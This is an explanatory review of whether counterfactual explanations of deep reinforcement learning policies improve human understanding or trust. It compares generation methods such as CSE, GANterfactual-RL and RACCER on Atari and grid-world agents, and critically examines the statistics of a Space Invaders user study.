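# Do counterfactual explanations of deep reinforcement learning policies improve human understanding or trust, and how can this be tested?

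## What a counterfactual explanation of a policy is meant to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its current situation (the state), picks one of the available actions, arrives in a new state and receives a number, the reward. Nobody tells it which action was correct. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over time. The resulting rule, which assigns an action to each state, is the agent's policy, usually written π. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and a reader cannot tell from its numerical weights why the agent chose a particular action.

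A counterfactual explanation addresses that question by showing how the situation would have had to differ for the agent to act differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the Atari game Pacman. A state here is a picture of the maze (strictly, the last four frames, so that the network has information about movement), and there are five actions: up, down, left, right and do nothing. A pill lies in the top right corner, but Pacman does not take the fastest path to it. The ghost in the maze may be keeping the agent away, or the network may have failed to pick out the fastest path. A second picture shows the maze without the ghost, and there Pacman goes right, along the fastest path. This shows that the agent can find the path and that it avoided it because of the ghost.

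### Counterfactual states and counterfactual trajectories

The altered picture is a counterfactual state, and it has a short formal definition. Let s be the query state, the actual situation whose action somebody wants explained, and let a = π(s) be the action that the agent takes there. Choose some other action a′. A counterfactual state is a state s′ that solves

minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′,

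where d measures how far apart the two states lie. In the example, s is the maze with the ghost, a′ is "right", and s′ is the maze without the ghost. The constraint is easy to check, since anyone who can run the agent can feed s′ back into the network and see which action comes out. The check is worth making. If the agent still goes left in the altered picture, the picture is simply a false explanation.

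The distance d is more problematic, because the definition leaves open what counts as close and does not require s′ to be a state the game could ever produce. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) also note in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that one situation can have many suitable counterfactuals, a problem called the Rashomon effect. For example, Pacman might also have turned right with the ghost still on the board but two corridors further away. A person who saw that counterfactual would learn something slightly different, namely roughly how much distance the agent keeps from the ghost.

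*Exploring counterfactuals in continuous action reinforcement learning* (Dong, 2025) uses "counterfactual" in another sense, for alternative actions that could have given better results. It studies counterfactual trajectories, the courses of events that would follow if the agent took a different action or started from a different state. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method, proposed by van der Waa and colleagues, for turning such trajectories into explanations. The software runs the agent's policy and an alternative policy from the query state for the same fixed number of steps, then reports the outcomes that occur only on the agent's path. For Pacman, this would mean sending him right despite the ghost and watching whether it catches him.

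A counterfactual state shows what would have made the agent go right, which is information about the policy. A counterfactual trajectory shows what would have happened if the agent had gone right, and that depends at least as much on the maze and the ghosts. Someone who watches Pacman go right and run into the ghost will probably conclude that the agent went left to avoid this. That may be true, but the trajectory alone does not establish it, because the network could have picked "left" for an unrelated reason.

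Neither kind is common. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers dated up to 2024 and repeats the observation that counterfactual methods are under-represented in the field.

### Why a policy is harder to explain than a classifier

The definition of a counterfactual state comes almost unchanged from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. The standard example is a bank's model that refuses a loan, where the counterfactual is a similar application that the model would have approved. A loan model makes one decision about one application and is done. An agent's action, as Huber and colleagues point out, belongs to a longer strategy, and rewards that arrive much later can shape it. What training maximises is the return,

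G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

In the Pacman example, suppose the agent went left to get a power pill, which would turn the ghosts blue for a while and let Pacman eat them for the highest reward in the game. Without the ghost, the agent would have no reason to follow this plan, so it would go right for the ordinary pill. The counterfactual state would be the same as before, even though the agent was hunting the ghost. Huber and colleagues take their picture as a sign that the agent was avoiding the ghost. This is the natural interpretation, but one altered state cannot rule out that the agent was hunting it.

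Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that because these tasks are sequential, researchers should widen the definition of a counterfactual. They list five things that a counterfactual could vary (the features of the state, the agent's goal, its preference among objectives, outside events, and social expectations) and three things that could change as a result (a single action, a plan, or a whole policy). The counterfactual state defined above is only one of the fifteen resulting kinds. Another is the statement that a car would have braked if it had preferred safety to speed.

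Part of the argument is debatable, because a policy without memory takes only the current state as input, so the state determines the action once the weights are fixed. But the argument about what people want to know still holds. A passenger is much more likely to ask why the car took this route than why it changed its steering angle slightly.

An agent's actions also have no labels marking which are correct. People label the training pictures for an image classifier, and anyone who sees a cat labelled "dog" knows that something has gone wrong. The designers of an agent specify only the reward, and the optimal strategy for that reward may still surprise people. Huber and colleagues trained one Pacman agent with a small reward for every step it survived, and another with the game's default rewards, which favour eating blue ghosts. The same turn at the same junction could be sensible for one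 agent and a blunder for the other, so an onlooker cannot check an interpretation of the agent's behaviour against what a good player would do. Because designers specify only the reward, there is also no training set to supply realistic examples, and a researcher who collects states by letting the agent play gets only the states its own policy reaches.

The last difficulty is reachability, meaning how few actions it takes to get from the query state to the counterfactual state. Gajcin gives a chess example in AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), an interview about the survey. Someone asks in what position moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move. The software returns a board that closely resembles the current one, but no sequence of legal moves leads to it from the current game. Two states with similar features can therefore be far apart in play.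 Gajcin and Dusparic would prefer an answer like their example from the strategy game StarCraft, where the agent would attack if the player first built an army.

How much reachability matters depends on what the explanation is for. It is required in cases like the loan because the person intends to act on the advice, and advice that nobody can follow is worthless. An onlooker who only wants to know how the agent plays does not need the board to be reachable, and an unreachable one might still show which pieces the network responds to. But the network's response to a board that never comes up in play may be a poor guide to its behaviour on boards that do.

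### The psychological case

The main reason to expect counterfactuals to help people comes from research on how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. His main conclusion is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened usually wants to know why P happened rather than some Q they expected. Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. If someone asks why Pacman went left when they expected it to go right, "left" is the fact and "right" is the foil.

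A contrast makes a decision easier to explain. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to mention the animal's six legs and leave out its wings and eyes. When people supply the foil (here, "spider"), they also show which part of the system they do not understand. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, draws on research on human reasoning to argue that counterfactuals can help developers and users understand inscrutable systems. She adds that some counterfactuals help comprehension more than others, and recommends the ones that people create for themselves as a guide.

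The psychological evidence is a good reason to try counterfactuals, but it does not show that they work, and applying it to generated pictures of a maze requires several further assumptions. Miller himself distinguishes the foil from the counterfactual. The foil is an outcome that did not occur (Pacman goes right), while the counterfactual is a situation in which the cause is missing (there is no ghost). Showing that people ask questions with a foil in mind does not establish that an altered situation is the best answer to give them. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that researchers often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations, and that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outcomes. Pacman has five actions, so the distinction still matters there.

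A good explanation addresses the foil the questioner has in mind. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the questioner expected her to leave the door closed, but a bad one if the questioner expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either. In everyday conversation, the listener infers the questioner's foil. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, the software chose the alternative direction, randomly at junctions, so participants may not have been wondering about that direction.

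*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks traditional theories could account for them even if they were. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think some why-questions have no foil, typically those people ask out of curiosity. Someone who has never seen the agent play could well ask such a question, since they have no expectations for it to violate.

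### Understanding, trust and satisfaction

Whether a counterfactual explanation helps depends on which outcome is measured, and the experiments measure four. Understanding is a person's ability to answer new questions about the agent correctly, such as what it will do in an unfamiliar maze, what goal it pursues, or where it fails. Stated trust is how much a person says they trust the agent or the explanation, usually on a rating scale. A person shows calibrated trust by relying on the agent where it is competent and not where it isn't. For example, they would let the ghost-avoiding agent play when the aim is to survive, but might well choose another when the aim is to score. Explanation satisfaction is a person's rating of how useful, complete or satisfying an explanation felt.

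There are good reasons not to substitute one of these for another. Byrne (2023), in *Good Explanations in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes how people think they understand a system very well until they have to explain how it works, then notice the gaps in their knowledge and lower their estimate. Miller observes that an explainer who wants to win trust may do better with a convincing explanation than with the true cause.

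A polished but false picture can therefore raise stated trust and satisfaction while understanding stays the same or gets worse. Understanding can also improve while satisfaction does not. Participants who saw Huber and colleagues' counterfactual states identified the agents' strategies better than participants who saw none, but they were no better at choosing the right agent for a task and no more satisfied.

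### Three links from score to trust

Researchers mostly use computed scores to compare methods for generating counterfactual states. The usual scores are validity (the share of altered states in which the agent takes the named action), proximity (how small the total change is), sparsity (how few features or pixels changed) and plausibility (how closely the altered state resembles one the game can produce). A better score helps people judge when to trust the agent only if three conditions hold.

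1. From score to explanation quality. A good explanation shows, in a form that a person can see, a difference to which the policy really responds. A method could score well without doing this. If faint changes to a few scattered pixels flip the network's action, validity is perfect and proximity nearly so, and a person sees two identical mazes.

2. From explanation quality to understanding. The person has to notice the difference, interpret it correctly and carry the lesson over to states that they have not seen. The missing ghost, which fits both an agent that avoids ghosts and one that hunts them, shows how a valid and perfectly clear picture can leave someone with the wrong idea of the policy.

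3. From understanding to calibrated trust. Knowing what an agent pursues does not settle when to rely on it, because that also takes knowledge of the task. Huber and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their own result on choosing agents. People often assume that a Pacman agent that survives longer will also collect more points, when an aggressive agent may do better because blue ghosts are worth so much.

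## How counterfactual states are generated and scored without people

Generating a counterfactual state means searching all the states in which the agent takes action a′ for the one nearest to the query state. Trying random images does not work for Atari games, because a frame holds tens of thousands of colour values and almost every combination of them looks like static. Researchers instead either train a neural network to draw the altered frame or play the game onward from the query state until they reach a state where the agent takes a′.

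### Searching the agent's internal representation

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) use a generative model to create counterfactual states. Later papers call this method CSE, short for counterfactual state explanations. They first split the trained agent's network in two. The first part, A, turns the state into a vector of 256 numbers, z = A(s), a compressed description called a latent representation. The second part turns z into a probability for each action. Whatever the agent responds to must pass through z, so z is a sensible place to look for a change that would alter the action.

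Drawing the altered frame requires more networks. An encoder E compresses the frame into 16 numbers, and a generator G redraws the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Changing the probabilities should then make G draw a frame to match. But when Olson and colleagues trained E and G only to reproduce frames, G did not use the probabilities, because the 16 numbers already held enough information to redraw the frame.

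The encoder E is therefore trained to make its encoding E(s) action-invariant, meaning that it contains no information about what the agent will do. A third network, the discriminator D, learns to predict the action probabilities from E(s), while E is adjusted to make those predictions as uninformative as possible. G then has to get all information about the action from the probabilities. The strength of this adjustment has to be tuned, because the frames look unrealistic if it is too strong, and changing the probabilities hardly changes the frame if it is too weak.

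It would be simplest now to set the probability of a′ to 1 and let G draw. Such an extreme vector may be unlike anything the agent outputs, though, and G could draw a poor frame from it. So Olson and colleagues add a Wasserstein autoencoder, a pair of networks (E_w and D_w) that maps z into a tidier space of 128 numbers and back again. Similar internal states lie close together in this space, and a point a few steps away still decodes into something the agent might produce. Starting from the query state's own point, the software moves in small steps towards the point z_w that minimises

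‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′)).

The first term keeps the search near the query state, and the second falls as the probability of a′ rises. The final point of the search is decoded into a new set of action probabilities, which G combines with the unchanged E(s) to generate the counterfactual state.

"Near" in this formula means near in the agent's internal representation, not necessarily on the screen. The search makes a′ likely at a latent point, before the image is generated. Huber and colleagues attribute the method's weak results to this, because the training for generating the final pixels doesn't require the agent to take a′ when it sees them.

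Generators also tend to lose small objects, such as the bullets in the shooting game Space Invaders. A bullet covers few pixels, so an error there adds little to the total compared with small errors across the whole background. Olson and colleagues made the training ignore errors of up to 2 on the 0–255 colour scale, which stopped the background errors from outweighing those in the bullets.

### Translating between actions

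GANterfactual-RL borrows from programs that turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. Such a program changes the animal and leaves the field behind it alone. Huber and colleagues treat each action as a kind of picture, or domain. All states in which Pacman goes left form one domain and all states in which he goes right form another:

A_i = {s : π(s) = a_i}.

To explain why he went left, the software translates the frame from the "left" domain into the "right" one.

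The translator is StarGAN, an existing model for translating images between several domains. Its generator G takes a frame s and a target action a′ and generates a new frame, G(s, a′). Its discriminator D predicts whether a frame is real or generated and which action the agent takes in it. Training minimizes three losses.

The adversarial loss is high when D can tell G's frames from real ones, so lowering it makes the frames look like the game. The classification loss, −log D_cls(a′ | G(s, a′)), is low when D assigns the generated frame to the target action. D learns to do this from real frames labelled with the agent's actual choices. The reconstruction loss,

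‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁,

compares the query frame with a round trip. If the software translates a "left" frame to "right" and back to "left", it should recover the original. This discourages changes that have nothing to do with the action. The generator's total loss is a weighted sum of the three.

None of these losses includes the agent. D only approximates the agent's choices, and where the approximation is poor, G can produce a frame that D assigns to the target action but that does not change the agent's action. Leaving the agent out does mean that the method needs only a record of states and actions, not access to the agent's weights. No loss directly measures the distance between s and s′, and the round trip from s to s′ and back is a looser requirement than a direct penalty on that distance.

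The quality of that record matters a lot. An agent that plays well repeats the same few routes and uses some actions far more than others. Huber and colleagues make the agent act at random a fifth of the time so that it reaches more varied states. They discard the random actions, remove duplicate frames and even out the number of frames per action. Skipping these steps for one Pacman agent lowered the share of generated frames that produced the intended action from 0.59 to 0.45.

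### Playing forward from the query state

Nothing in CSE or GANterfactual-RL refers to the rules of the game, so both can draw a situation that play could never produce. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, do without drawing. They look for a sequence of actions that leads from the query state x to a state x′ in which the agent picks a′. Their search prefers sequences that do well on three properties:

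- Reachability, R, is the number of actions in the sequence.
- Fidelity, F, is one minus the probability that the agent itself would choose those actions. The software estimates this from the agent's Q-values, its predictions of the return from each action.
- Stochastic certainty, S, is one minus the probability that the agent picks a′ once the sequence has run. It matters in games with an element of chance, where the same actions can end in different states.

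Despite the names, a low value is good in all three cases. The fidelity term rules out explanations that are true but misleading. In Gajcin and Dusparic's example, an agent has to fetch either a red or a blue key before it opens a door. "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" may be correct, but it misrepresents how the agent plays if the agent always goes for the blue key.

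The software combines the properties into one loss, L = αR + βF + γS, and grows a tree with x at the root and a branch for every action, each leading to a new state. In each of 300 rounds it walks down the tree, balancing branches that have scored well against branches it has rarely tried, then adds the next states and passes their scores back up. To estimate S, it replays the sequence ten times and counts how often the agent ends up choosing a′. When the tree is complete, the software discards every state in which the agent does not choose a′ and returns the remaining state with the lowest loss. A person can see both the counterfactual state and the route to it.

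### What the scores measure

Validity is a simple proportion. If N is the number of counterfactual states and N_T the number in which the agent really takes the named action, then

validity = N_T / N.

For pictures, Huber and colleagues define the other two common scores as

proximity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₁ / (255 · n)

sparsity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₀ / n,

where n is the number of colour values in the frame, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. The first norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. The second counts how many values changed at all. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and high is good. Gajcin and Dusparic report sparsity the other way round, as the share of features that did change, so in their results low is good.

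Proximity is a poor measure of what a person can see. Suppose one method changes 1% of an image's colour values by 128, half the scale. Its proximity is 1 − 0.01 × 128/255, or 0.995. Another method changes every value by 1, for a proximity of 1 − 1/255, or 0.996. The second image scores higher, although nobody could tell it from the original, while the first has a conspicuous patch or a scatter of bright dots. Sparsity does separate them, at 0.99 for the first and 0 for the second, but a shift of 1 lowers it as much as a shift of 128.

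Neither score shows how close a method came to the smallest change that would have worked. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that verifying this minimum takes a lot of computation. Proximity can rank two methods, but both may be far from the minimum.

High validity and high proximity together can be a bad sign. Searching the pixels directly for the smallest change that makes Pacman go right would follow the standard method for creating an adversarial example, an input with changes too faint to see that flip a network's output. Judging plausibility by eye would not catch such a picture, since it is almost identical to a real frame.

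This is why Olson and colleagues did not score their counterfactual states by the probability that the agent assigns to a′. That probability can be high for an adversarial picture or one that any player would immediately recognise as fake. They had tried the Contrastive Explanation Method, an existing method that works on individual pixels, but its pictures were either identical to the query state or covered in "snow".

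Researchers have no common formula for plausibility. In a small grid world, they can write down the rules and check each state against them. Gajcin and Dusparic count a state of Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery squares, as realistic if it contains an agent and a goal, which is a very weak test. Nobody has a comparable list of rules for an Atari frame. Huber and colleagues rely on the adversarial loss to keep their frames realistic and report no plausibility score, while Olson and colleagues asked people to rate how real the frames looked.

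### Scores on Atari games

Huber and colleagues compared CSE with GANterfactual-RL on three Pacman agents and two Space Invaders agents. Besides the two Pacman agents described in the last section, they trained one that earned reward only for eating power pills. The Space Invaders agents came from Olson and colleagues, who had trained one of them without letting it see its own ship.

| Agent | Actions | Validity: CSE | Validity: GANterfactual-RL | Proximity: CSE | Proximity: GANterfactual-RL | Sparsity: CSE | Sparsity: GANterfactual-RL |
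|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, default rewards | 5 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.992 | 0.997 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Pacman, power pills | 5 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Pacman, survival | 5 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 6 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 6 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

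GANterfactual-RL is ahead in every row and is also faster, taking about a hundredth of a second per picture. An agent whose response to the altered frame was unrelated to the requested action would still match it one time in five in Pacman (a validity of 0.20) and one time in six in Space Invaders (0.17). CSE's validity is no higher than this chance level for four of the five agents, so its changes to the frame apparently don't make those agents more likely to take the requested action.

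GANterfactual-RL scores between two and four times the chance level, and Huber and colleagues are right that 0.5 is a better score with five actions than with two. But the comparison with chance doesn't help a person looking at a single explanation. More than half of the pictures for the survival agent are false, meaning the agent does not do what the caption claims. Anyone who can run the agent could find these pictures and leave them out.

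The proximity scores barely differ, all lying between 0.992 and 0.998, but they are more informative when combined with sparsity. For the Pacman agent with default rewards, GANterfactual-RL changed 27% of the colour values, and a proximity of 0.997 means that those values moved by about 3 points out of 255 on average. CSE changed 67% of the values, also by about 3 points. Both scores must therefore mostly reflect faint noise across the frame. A person would notice a ghost vanishing, but a ghost takes up so little of the screen that its removal barely affects either score. Olson and colleagues evidently knew that the changes are hard to spot, because they added a coloured overlay to mark them.

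The validity check has a further weakness on Atari. The agent's input is the last four frames, but both generators produce only one. To run the check, Huber and colleagues copy the generated frame four times and feed the stack to the agent, so the input shows no motion. A ghost two squares from Pacman could be approaching or moving away, and the agent's choice in the query state may have depended on which. The check can therefore pass or fail a counterfactual when a moving scene would give the opposite result.

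Some of the changed actions may not come from the edit. To find out how many, one could copy the unaltered query frame four times and count how often the action changes, but the published metrics do not include this control. Huber and colleagues say they keep only the latest frame because it generally influences the decision most. That is plausible for finding a path through a maze, but less so for dodging a bullet.

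### Scores in grid worlds

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in two much simpler games, Frozen Lake and Stochastic GridWorld. In Stochastic GridWorld, the agent has to line up with a dragon on a 5 × 5 board and shoot it. Trees and walls that the agent has chopped down may grow back. The third row of the table below is the product of the first two.

| Score | GridWorld: GANterfactual-RL | GridWorld: RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake: RACCER |
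|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that got a counterfactual | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Validity of those returned | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| Requests that got a valid one | 58% | 75% | 46% | 81% |
| Realistic | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Proximity (high is good) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Sparsity (low is good) | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Reachability (low is good) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
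| Fidelity (low is good) | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Stochastic uncertainty (low is good) | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

RACCER's validity is always 1.0 because the software deletes every state that fails the validity check before it returns anything. GANterfactual-RL could also reach 1.0 by discarding its failures. A fair comparison uses the share of requests that got a valid answer. RACCER is still ahead on this measure, by 75% to 58% and by 81% to 46%, but the gap is smaller than the gap in validity.

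Much of RACCER's shortfall comes from requests that its search cannot meet. For example, if the dragon stands at the right-hand edge of the board, a well-trained agent never needs to go left, and none of its actions moves the dragon. Gajcin and Dusparic attribute 80 of the 123 unanswered requests in GridWorld to cases like this, which leaves 43 real failures in 500. In Frozen Lake, they attribute 72 of 77 to such cases, which leaves 5 in 400, or 1.25% (the paper prints 0.0125%).

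Whether these requests are impossible, as they claim, depends on the question. "It would go left if the dragon were on the left" is a good answer for someone who wants to know what the agent responds to. A generator that draws new states can give that answer, but RACCER can only use states that can still occur in the current game.

The bottom three rows favour RACCER because they measure the properties it optimises. To score GANterfactual-RL on them, Gajcin and Dusparic searched for each of its states among those the agent could reach within 20 actions, and gave any they did not find the worst possible score, 1. Its scores of 0.98 to 1.0 mean they found hardly any. In Frozen Lake, all of GANterfactual-RL's states counted as realistic but almost none were found in that search, which shows how much a state's plausibility depends on the rule used to judge it.

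RACCER also leads on proximity and sparsity, which is more surprising. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect this is because GANterfactual-RL was designed for images, while the states in these games are short lists of features. If they are right, the result is weak evidence about Atari games, where no one has compared the two methods.

Gajcin and Dusparic also generated counterfactuals for agents that had received only a tenth of the training, since developers often need to debug a partly trained agent. GANterfactual-RL's validity in Frozen Lake fell from 0.46 to 0.20, and its share of realistic states in GridWorld fell from 76% to 47%. The paper describes RACCER's performance as comparable to before, which is roughly true of the states it returned, but in Frozen Lake it returned a state for only 43.5% of requests, down from 80.75%.

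### Generators since 2025

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tests both approaches on a more practical problem, a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. The agent moves bikes among five stations to prevent shortages, and 38 features describe each state. The paper compares the original RACCER with two versions that replace its tree search with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of action sequences and recombines the best ones. RACCER-Advance searches forward from the present, while RACCER-Rewind goes back a few steps and looks for what would have had to happen differently for the agent to decide otherwise now.

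The main gain is speed. RACCER needed 191 seconds per counterfactual, RACCER-Rewind 71 and RACCER-Advance 35. GANterfactual-RL took less than a thousandth of a second, after about 14 hours of training. The faster methods changed more features, so their counterfactuals were less sparse. GANterfactual-RL changed 69% of the features, RACCER-Rewind and RACCER-Advance a little under 60%, and the original RACCER 31%. All four methods scored about the same on proximity, from 0.557 to 0.567.

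RACCER takes its states from the simulator, so all of them were plausible, compared with 82% of GANterfactual-RL's. A state counted as plausible if it met three rules about station capacity, for example that a station cannot hold more bikes than it has room for. Such a state could still contain more bikes than the scheme owns.

All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the 100 states that Gajcin and colleagues selected. However, the researchers counted any change of action as a success. Each action specifies a source station, a destination and a number of bikes up to ten, which makes about 250 possible actions, so sending six bikes instead of the agent's seven would count. The researchers did not test people's understanding, and they name user studies as the next step.

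When actions are continuous, such as an insulin dose or an engine throttle, there is no short list of alternatives from which to pick a′. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for counterfactual trajectories. Given a recorded stretch of behaviour τ, they train a new policy to produce a stretch τ′ from the same starting state that maximises

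G(τ′) − λD(τ, τ′),

where G is the total reward, D measures how far the two sequences of actions differ, and λ sets how much difference to tolerate. In their illustration, small changes to one hour of insulin doses raise the reward for keeping a diabetic patient's blood sugar in range from 12.8 to 13.7.

In Lunar Lander, a rocket-landing game, Dong and colleagues' method found a better trajectory for 81% of the test cases, while rerunning the original policy found one for 61%. With gravity varied, the figures were 82% and 50%. Each test set held only 12 trajectories. A user can also fix the action in certain states, such as a dose set by a doctor, but this can make better trajectories harder to find. When Dong and colleagues required zero throttle whenever the lander drifted sideways slowly, their method's success rate fell from 81% to 31%.

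They did not test the explanations on people, and they mention driving only as a future application. Like other counterfactual trajectories, theirs may reveal little about the policy. For example, a patient might learn that a smaller dose at ten o'clock would have been better, but not why the policy chose the larger one.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses a reverse world model, a network that predicts which states could have come before the present one. The network generates an earlier state in which the agent would have taken the action the user expected. This method was also tested with people, with favourable results.

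Research on counterfactuals for image classifiers has largely moved to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. *FiRe* (2026), a paper on explaining classifiers, calls them a major direction because they have learned so much about what real images look like. One method it reviews, ACE, starts with an adversarial change, which can score well on validity and proximity without meaning anything to a person, and uses the diffusion model to make it meaningful.

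There seems to be no published counterpart for explaining policies. The closest work is *Look Back* (2026), which trains a diffusion model on Chrome's built-in dinosaur game and generates the frames that would have followed a different action, keeping the game's random events the same. The counterfactual frames did well on computed metrics, but their purpose is to train better policies, and nobody used them to explain one.

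Of the three new methods meant to explain an agent, one was tested on people. This is roughly in line with an older review from February 2022. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which has the same title as the later review by Saulières, found user studies in 12 of 49 papers (24%). Gyevnar and Towers say researchers in the field overwhelmingly prefer to measure an explanation's fidelity to the agent and its performance instead.

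## The Space Invaders experiment on finding a flawed agent

Olson and colleagues tested CSE on people in two Space Invaders studies published in 2021. In the game, a green ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at descending rows of aliens and takes cover under three barriers. One study measured how real the generated pictures looked, and the other tested whether they helped people identify which of two agents was flawed.

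### How real the pictures looked

Thirty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes, then rated 30 images on a scale from 1 ("completely fake") to 6 ("completely real"). Ten images were real frames, ten were CSE's counterfactual states, and ten came from an ablated model, a version of CSE stripped down to little more than its generator. The real frames averaged 4.97, the counterfactual states 4.00 ("more than half real" on the scale), and the ablated model's images 1.93.

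Olson and colleagues report that the difference between 4.00 and 4.97 was not statistically significant (p = 0.458), and conclude that the counterfactual states looked nearly real but not perfect. The averages support that wording, but the p-value shows only that the test failed to detect a difference, not that the two kinds of image looked equally real. To show equality, the researchers would have had to choose beforehand the largest gap they would count as negligible, then show that the true gap was smaller. The estimated gap was almost a full point.

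The p-value is also odd. It comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired ratings by size and checks whether the differences in one direction outweigh those in the other. A one-sided p-value near 0.5 means the two directions almost balance, which is hard to reconcile with averages a point apart. The paper does not say whether the ratings were paired by person or by image.

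An earlier workshop paper on the same study, *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019), includes a result that the 2021 paper omits. Participants also watched the agent play and rated their understanding of it before and after seeing ten counterfactual states. The rating rose for 15 people, fell for 8 and stayed the same for 7 (p = 0.098). This is weak evidence that people even felt they understood the agent better. Olson, Neal and colleagues acknowledge that an objective measure would be better, and the second study provided one.

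### An agent that could not see its own ship

The second study needed an agent with a fault that people could not spot by watching it play, and such an agent was hard to make. When Olson and colleagues hid half the screen from an agent, it played only in the visible half. An agent that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were during training. An agent that could not see the aliens never learned to play well.

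They settled on an agent that could not see its own ship. After 160 million game steps of training, its average score was almost equal to a normal agent's, so the score did not reveal the flaw either.

Sixty people took part, 30 for each of two kinds of explanation. About half were undergraduates, and none were experts in machine learning. The procedure had six steps:

1. Participants played Space Invaders for five minutes.
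2. They watched one video of each agent clearing all the aliens, in random order. They then said which agent had a malfunction in its sensors, or that they could not tell, and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.
3. A facilitator explained the counterfactuals without using that word. Her example was a self-driving car that would go straight on instead of turning right if a fallen tree blocked the turning.
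4. Participants studied 20 explanations in random order, ten for each agent, for at least 30 seconds each. Every explanation showed the original frame, the changed frame and a copy of the original with the changes highlighted in blue. For each one, participants ticked the objects that they thought the agent paid attention to.
5. The software showed them a table and a chart of how often they had ticked each object for each agent. They then answered the two questions from step 2 again.
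6. They wrote a short reflection on what had influenced their decision.

One group saw CSE's counterfactual states, and the other saw nearest-neighbour counterfactuals, which are real frames from the agent's play. To find each nearest neighbour, the software searched 25 million recorded frames for those where the agent took a different action, then picked the one closest to the query state in the agent's internal representation. Both groups saw counterfactuals for the same 20 query states, but the alternative action could differ between groups. For CSE, Olson and colleagues chose the action that required the largest change in the representation, because many alternatives left the picture looking the same. For the nearest neighbours, they chose the action that gave the closest match, because distant matches looked nothing like the query state.

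### Results

| | Chose the flawed agent | Chose the normal agent | Could not tell | Named the ship as the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated states, first answer | 17 (57%) | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Generated states, second answer | 27 (90%) | 2 | 1 | 18 (60%) |
| Nearest neighbours, first answer | 19 (63%) | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours, second answer | 14 (47%) | 9 | 7 | 5 (17%) |

The last column is the most informative. After watching the videos, 36 of the 60 participants identified the flawed agent, but none of them could say what was wrong with it. Someone guessing at random would get both answers right one time in eight, so about seven people would be expected to do so. The videos evidently led people to suspect the wrong objects. People can therefore identify the flawed agent without understanding its fault. Among those who saw generated states, the 18 who named the ship are better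 evidence of understanding than the 27 who identified the flawed agent.

The paper's p-values for choosing the flawed agent contradict each other. It first reports that people did significantly better with both kinds of explanation (p = 0.0011 for the generated states and p = 0.0009 for the nearest neighbours). Later it gives p-values of 10⁻⁹ and 0.1432 for what look like the same two comparisons. The first claim about nearest neighbours must be wrong, because fewer people chose the flawed agent after seeing them.

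The counts suggest where the first pair came from. A chi-square test that treats the first answers as the expected counts gives both values, to within rounding. For the nearest neighbours, the test statistic is

(9 − 9)²/9 + (14 − 19)²/19 + (7 − 2)²/2 = 13.8,

and 12.5 of that comes from the rise in "can't tell" answers from two to seven. The test picked up growing uncertainty, and the paper reported it as success. The value of 10⁻⁹ has no such explanation. An ordinary chi-square comparison of 27 correct answers out of 30 with 17 out of 30 gives about 0.004.

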